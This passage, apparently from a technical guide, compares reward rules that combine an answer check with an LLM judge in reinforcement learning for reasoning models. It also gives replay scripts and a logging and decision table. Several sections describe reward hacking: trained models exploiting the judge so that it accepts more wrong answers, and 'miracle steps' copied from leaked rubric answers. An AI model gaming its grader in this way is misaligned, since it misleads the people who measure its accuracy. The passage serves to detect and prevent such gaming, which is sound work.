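| Hard gate | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| *Hybrid Reinforcement*, with division | +1.53, +0.22, −0.65, −1.09 |
| Garg and colleagues | −0.46, −0.55, −0.61, −0.64 |
| *NGRPO* | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| *Know What You Know*, before scaling | −1, −1, −1, −1 |

Training with CoRPO's baseline can still favour persuasive wrong answers. When an update lowers the probability of the sampled responses, other responses become more likely, and the kind penalised least loses the least probability. If the model never solves a problem, the threshold is the same constant every time, and in the basic form of the method, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the update. The model therefore still drifts toward what the judge prefers, though individual updates differ. To remove this preference, the run must also discard the judge's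 ranking of wrong answers, as the two uniform penalties do.

Uniform penalties discourage wrong answers without showing the model what to do instead, and they make the good steps in failed attempts less likely along with the bad ones. If the check can't parse a problem's reference answer, they also discourage right answers every time the problem comes up, whereas an ordinary gate would leave the model unchanged. *NGRPO* also changes the advantages in groups that mix right and wrong answers. When one answer in eight is right, its advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76.

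### Credit for intermediate results a program can check

Partial credit is safer when a program awards it. *LeTS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions by searching several times. When a response gets the answer wrong, the method compares the documents that response retrieved with those from a successful response in the same group. It pairs each search with one from the successful response, then scores it by dividing the number of documents both searches found by the number found by at least one of them.

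These scores adjust the response's ordinary advantage step by step. Suppose a wrong response has an advantage of −1, its three searches have match scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the strength of the adjustment is 0.3. The searches then get advantages of −0.63, −1 and −1.37. All three stay negative, but the useful search is penalized less than the useless one. A much stronger adjustment could make the useful search's advantage positive. Persuasive writing can't raise the scores, because they depend only on which documents each search returned.

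Zhang and colleagues also penalise repeated searches in successful responses. Together, the two scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy from 38.95% to 41.56% on average over four benchmarks. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 42.4% to 51.2%. On the other three, the change was between −0.4 and +1.1 points. The more solid benefit was a 31% drop in the number of searches.

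This method doesn't recover signal from all-wrong groups, since it needs a successful response to compare with and skips the comparison when there isn't one. A team could instead use stored intermediate results, such as the value a derivation should reach halfway. A program can extract and compare those even when every final answer is wrong. But as StructReward showed earlier, a valid solution by another route gets little credit.

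### Making right answers more common

The remaining remedies leave the gate in place and try to get more right answers through it.

#### Hints during training

Hints can make all-wrong groups less common while wrong answers still earn nothing. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.05 to 0.3, the share of groups of eight with no correct answers falls from 66% to 6%, and 74% of groups then have at least two correct answers.

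In Tu and colleagues' study, the hints were worked solutions to each problem's easier parts. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 14 of the 46 test problems (30.4%) after training without hints, 18 (39.1%) after training with hints written by o3-mini, and 21 (45.6%) after training with hints written by experts. A general model of the same size solved 9, 16 and 19 problems, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals for its gains over training without hints run from 4 to 26 percentage points with o3-mini's hints and from 9 to 33 with the experts'.

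o3-mini both supplied hints and judged the proofs, so results on problems with exact answers are a useful check. On MATH-500, the general model scored 77.8% after training without hints and 84.5% after training with hints from o3-mini. Reversing the order of the expert hints and removing their labels eliminated about half of the improvement on the exam problems.

More frequent success probably explains only part of the gain from expert hints. Before training, the hints raised the general model's pass rate only from about 21% to 30%. Tu and colleagues used groups of two answers, so if every problem had the average pass rate, the share of all-wrong groups would fall only from 63% to 49%. The model may also have learned from the hints as examples of good solutions. But it solved 15 problems after imitating solutions with the expert hints, without reinforcement learning, and 19 after training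 on the gated reward.

This approach needs a source of hints, and these problems were unusual in having graded parts with reference solutions. A hint that gives away too much also lets the model reach the answer without learning the step it was missing.

#### Letting the rubric guide a second attempt

In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the rubric to improve an answer as well as to grade it.

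1. The model writes seven responses, and a judge marks each one against the rubric.
2. If the best response meets every criterion, the model writes an ordinary eighth response.
3. Otherwise, the model sees its best response and the criteria that response failed, and writes an improved version as the eighth.
4. The update treats the improved version as an answer to the original question. It gives extra weight to tokens the model would have been unlikely to write unaided.

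A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.8% on mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks. Training on the answer check alone gave 52.3%, and training on the rubric without second attempts gave 53.7%. Leaving out the test in step 2, so that the model always revised its best response, cut the result to 53.8%. These figures use each run's best checkpoint.

A wrong answer can get a substantial reward if its reasoning is convincing. A response gets full marks if it meets all the factual criteria, which cover intermediate and final results. Otherwise, it gets the weighted share of all the criteria it met, including those about the reasoning process.

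But those process criteria contributed little. Removing them lowered the rubric reward's score from 53.7% to 53.5% and the full method's score from 55.8% to 55.2%. Most of the benefit came from factual criteria and second attempts, both of which can be used with a gate.

In a gated version, the judge would choose which failed attempt to revise and what to point out, and the revision would earn credit only if it passed the answer check. If seven attempts fail and the revision passes, the revision gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If the revision fails too, the group has no effect. A bad judge would waste an attempt, but it couldn't reward a wrong answer.

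However, the criteria must not reveal the answer. If a failed criterion states the correct value, the model can copy it into the revision and pass the check without a valid derivation, which would teach the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found. Criteria that point out a mistake without correcting it are safer.

Supplying a complete solution is simpler but seems to work less well for reasoning. *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the correct output to all-wrong groups as the only positive example, in a task where the model picks the better of two outputs. For longer reasoning, Bi and colleagues tested a method that mixes o3's solutions into the groups. It averaged 50.5%, below the answer check alone, which they attribute to how much o3's solutions differ from the model's own writing.

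#### Sampling more, or dropping the group

A run can also keep sampling until a right answer appears. For a 90% chance of at least one, it needs 45 responses at a pass rate of 0.05, 230 at 0.01 and about 2,300 at 0.001. Checking answers before judging them at least avoids judge calls on the wrong ones.

Sampling many responses to a hard problem also makes it more likely that the check will accept a wrong answer. If the model can't solve the problem and the check accepts 0.3% of wrong answers, there is a 50% chance that at least one wrong answer will pass within 230 responses. That answer then gets the large advantage of a lone success. A run should therefore cap the number of attempts and apply a stricter check to any answer that passes after a long series of failures.

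DAPO drops all-wrong groups and samples other problems instead. This avoids the expense and the risk, but it leaves the hardest problems out of the update. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, DAPO averaged about the same as GRPO, although the two also differ in other ways. A dropped problem can return later in training. If practice on other problems has raised the model's pass rate on it from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance that a group of eight answers includes a right one rises from 8% to 57%.

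## Choosing a rule and checking it before and during training

The right rule depends on how often the model solves its training problems and on how reliable the answer check and the judge are. A team can measure all three before training by having the starting model answer the problems and storing its responses.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 problems, with a group of eight answers to each. The model has a pass rate of 0.01 on 300 of the problems, 0.3 on 400 and 0.9 on the other 300.

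### Estimating pass rates

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, samples 16 responses per question to estimate how often training groups will contain both right and wrong answers. Sixteen responses per question give good averages over a large batch, but putting each question's estimated success rate p into (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size, overstates the number of all-wrong groups.

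If k of K responses are right, the estimated share of all-wrong groups of size G is C(K − k, G)/C(K, G), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This estimate is correct on average. For example, if one of 16 responses is right, a random eight of them would miss it half the time, whereas (1 − p)^8 with p = 1/16 gives a 60% chance that all eight are wrong.

The sampling should use the same temperature and token limit as training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. The smallest model solved 33% of held-out problems when it always chose the most likely next token, but only about 22% of training problems under the random sampling used in training.

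### Checking the answer check

Correct answers that the check missed are easiest to find among rejected answers with high judge scores. Haosen Wang examined 300 such answers from runs in which the answer format had drifted and found the parser had misread 17 (5.7%). Twelve of the 17 came from one pairing of model and judge, so a sample from the other runs would have missed most of the errors.

Wrongly accepted answers matter most on hard problems. In the invented batch, there are 2,400 responses to the 300 hardest problems, and about 24 are right. If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers, it also passes about 24 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers to these problems are wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted answers from the whole batch would include only one or two from the hard problems, so someone should read all 48 accepted answers to those problems.

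Counting rejections by type of question or answer also helps. Yue and Vance changed a grader's verdicts on 12 correct training answers from one category. When the grader rejected four of them instead of none, the model's refusal rate on new questions in that category rose from 31% to 85%. Overall refusal rates can hide such a loss. Models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally frequent random rejections. Mathematics runs rarely reward abstaining, so the effect there may be smaller.

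### Testing the judge

Grading the same responses several times shows how much of the judge's ranking is noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the chance that a response whose true score is one standard deviation from the group mean gets an advantage with the correct sign:

P = Φ((s/σ) / √(1 − 1/G)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true scores within the group, σ is the standard deviation of the judge's random error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the grades in groups whose answers are all correct have a standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated grades of one response have a standard deviation of 0.04. The true scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.03 (√(0.05² − 0.04²)), and P is 79% for groups of eight. Most responses are closer to the mean, so the judge gets their signs wrong more often. The formula doesn't cover consistent bias,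 such as a preference for long answers.

A judge may also give every response in a group the same grade. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges partly by the share of groups in which this happens. In one of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, all eight responses got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups.

The judge's ranking of wrong answers needs its own test. One way is to take 100 groups in which every answer is wrong and show a knowledgeable reader the attempts the judge scored highest and lowest in each group, without the scores. The reader picks the one closer to a solution. If the judge's preferences were random, the reader would agree with the judge in 61 or more groups less than 2% of the time.

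Rubric scores above zero can be common without being very informative. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), 94.2% of 770 agent attempts had an average rubric score above zero, but the scores correlated only weakly with pass rates (0.36, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.57). That correlation also reflects differences between tasks and models, which don't help rank attempts at the same problem.

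### Replaying the stored responses

Once every stored response has a c and a q, a script can calculate what each rule would do with them:

```
for each rule:
    for each stored group:
        r = [reward(rule, c[i], q[i]) for each response i]
        A = advantages(r)       # the training run's own function
        wrong_up   += count of i with c[i] == 0 and A[i] > 0
        right_down += count of i with c[i] == 1 and A[i] < 0
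        no_signal  += 1 if every A[i] is zero
```

The last count corresponds to a measure in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), the share of prompts whose rewards vary under a given rule.

The script should also confirm that the lowest reward for a right answer exceeds the highest reward for a wrong one. With a hard gate and no reward terms outside it, the gap should be at least b. *EnGRICH* (2026) proves a gap of at least 1 for its own gated reward when responses have a valid format.

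Garg and colleagues sampled 128 responses for each of 80 tasks, then repeatedly drew groups of eight from them. This method produces more groups from stored responses, and repeating the replay on those groups shows how much the counts vary by chance.

OpenEnv can score a stored dataset with the same code used in training, and it keeps each component's latest score in `last_score`. If an offline loop never resets the rubric and `Sequential` skips the judge, the judge's `last_score` may be left over from an earlier response. A hook that records a score only when the judge runs avoids this error.

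The replay measures the judge only at the start of training, before the model has learned to exploit it, so even a good result is a best case. The best judge in Haosen Wang's experiments accepted 16% of the smallest model's wrong answers before training and 47% later. Still, judges that separated right from wrong answers better at the start generally ended up accepting fewer wrong ones.

### What the counts show for 1,000 problems

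The group probabilities give these expected counts for the invented batch.

| Right answers in the group | p = 0.01 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 277 | 23 | 0 | 300 |
| One | 22 | 79 | 0 | 101 |
| Two to seven | 1 | 298 | 171 | 470 |
| All eight | 0 | 0 | 129 | 129 |

If the judge's scores differ in every group, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Groups with a signal | Groups where a wrong answer gains | Groups where the judge alone sets the update |
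|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 571 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition, w = 0.3 | 1,000 | at least 300 | 429 |
| Hard gate or tie-breaking | 700 | 0 | 129 |

If half the responses in each all-wrong group score above the group's mean, addition reinforces 1,200 wrong responses, or 15% of the 8,000. Garg and colleagues counted a similar share, 18%, in an early batch of a real run. Groups with one right answer can add to the 1,200.

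For this batch, I would start with a hard gate. Under an additive rule, the judge's score alone would determine the reward differences within 300 groups where every answer is wrong, and 277 of those groups come from problems the model almost never solves. An additive rule makes sense only if the judge has passed the test on wrong answers.

The base reward b should be about 0.9, because b = 0.6 could give a right answer a negative advantage in the 164 groups where six or seven of the eight answers are right. The 129 groups where all eight are right also need a minimum spread in judge scores, or a minimum divisor, because b has no effect on them.

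Checking answers first reduces judge calls from 8,000 to about 3,144. But 2,160 of those are for problems the model already solves 90% of the time, so the judge's scores would mostly help refine answers to easy problems. Replacing some of these with problems of medium difficulty would give the judge more useful comparisons. The hardest 300 problems take up 2,400 responses but yield only 23 groups with any right answers, so they need hints or should be saved for later in training.

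A team could instead train a model with each rule and compare the results, but small differences take many runs to detect. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per rule, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. The replay avoids this noise because it compares the rules on identical responses, but it can't predict final accuracy.

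### A decision table

The pass-rate limits below are rough and assume groups of eight responses. A batch of mixed problems can use different rows for different problems, because advantages are computed only among responses to the same problem.

| Pass rate | Answer check | Judge's ranking of wrong answers | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Reliable | Any | Hard gate with b of at least 0.9 and a minimum spread |
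| 0.1 to 0.8 | Reliable | Any | Hard gate with b from 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Below 0.1 | Reliable | Poor or untested | Hard gate, with hints or easier problems |
| Below 0.1 | Reliable | Follows progress | Hard gate, plus a small judge reward in all-wrong groups, without dividing by the standard deviation |
| Any | Misses many right answers | Follows progress | Repair the check; until then, addition with a low w and no division |
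| Any | Misses many right answers | Poor or untested | Repair the check; until then, leave disputed answers out of the update |
| Any | Accepts many wrong answers | Any | Repair the check before adding a judge |

A team that wants to give the judge more influence should start by doing so among right answers. When Ye and colleagues sampled more responses but kept only four for each update, the judge's selection became stricter and accuracy eventually fell. The decline came later in the version that used the judge only on right answers.

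### What to log

- **Judge scores of right and wrong answers, separately.** Under a gate, this means judging a sample of wrong answers outside the reward. As the model improves, its remaining wrong answers come from harder problems, so the comparison should use problems it fails at both checkpoints.
- **Shares of all-wrong and all-right groups.** These counts should use c, not the total reward. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, the researchers replaced the images with gray canvases in some runs, and 95–100% of groups were all wrong at the start. The share of non-zero advantages was still 26–32% over the first five steps, mostly because responses differed in format.
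- **Accuracy on held-out problems.** With 500 problems, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500.
- **Length of right answers.** This comparison should use problems the model solves at both checkpoints.
- **Scores from a second judge.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades responses every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the gap between the two judges and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a judge from the training judge's own family showed less of the damage.

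Verma also recommends storing the full responses with each reward component and the version numbers of the reward code and parser. A team can then rescore an old run after changing either one.

Haosen Wang's runs show why it is necessary to measure held-out accuracy. One 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smallest model's held-out answers to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 33% to 25%. Its accuracy on training samples rose from 24% to a peak of 39%, so both training curves would have looked healthy. Most of the rise in training accuracy came from less random sampling, which made the model give its preferred answers more often.

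However, held-out accuracy can stay flat for reasons other than the judge. When Haosen Wang rewarded answers according to the answer key instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smallest still showed no detectable gain. A control run that uses only the answer check makes it possible to tell whether the judge is at fault.

### What to change first

| Pattern | Likely cause | First change |
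|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers' judge scores rise under addition, but held-out accuracy doesn't | Wrong answers earn judge credit | Switch to a hard gate |
| The same pattern under a gate | Wrong answers share a style that the judge rewards in right ones | Raise b, then make the criteria more specific |
| Right answers' scores rise with the training judge but not the second judge | The model exploits the training judge's errors | Split broad criteria into single conditions and grade more than once |
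| Right answers get longer, but accuracy stays flat | The judge or rubric rewards length | Penalise length in right answers only |
| The share of all-wrong groups stays high | The problems are too hard, or the check can't parse the answers | Read rejected answers with high judge scores, then add hints |
| All-right groups become common and accuracy falls | Judge noise drives more of the updates | Raise the minimum spread |
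| Training accuracy rises, but held-out accuracy doesn't | The check accepts wrong answers, or sampling has become less random | Read newly accepted answers and test at the training temperature |

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) supports the change when the judge is unreliable. The developers trained an agent to operate phones, using a judge to decide whether it had completed each task. They replaced the overall verdict with a set of specific conditions, required the agent to meet all of them, and judged each attempt five times. The success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%, but they made these changes together, so it is unclear which helped most.

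Rising length can also come from the way the software averages the loss over tokens. Verma found this in some runs and corrected the averaging instead of the reward. Verma also found that reward curves lagged behind changes in the model by about 50 to 100 steps, so a few flat steps aren't a good reason to change the rule.

The replay is worth repeating during training because the counts change as the model improves. If the pass rate in the invented batch rises from 0.3 to 0.6 on the medium problems and from 0.9 to 0.98 on the easy ones, the number of all-right groups rises from 129 to about 262. The judge's scores alone then determine the reward differences within more than a quarter of the groups, even though the rule hasn't changed.
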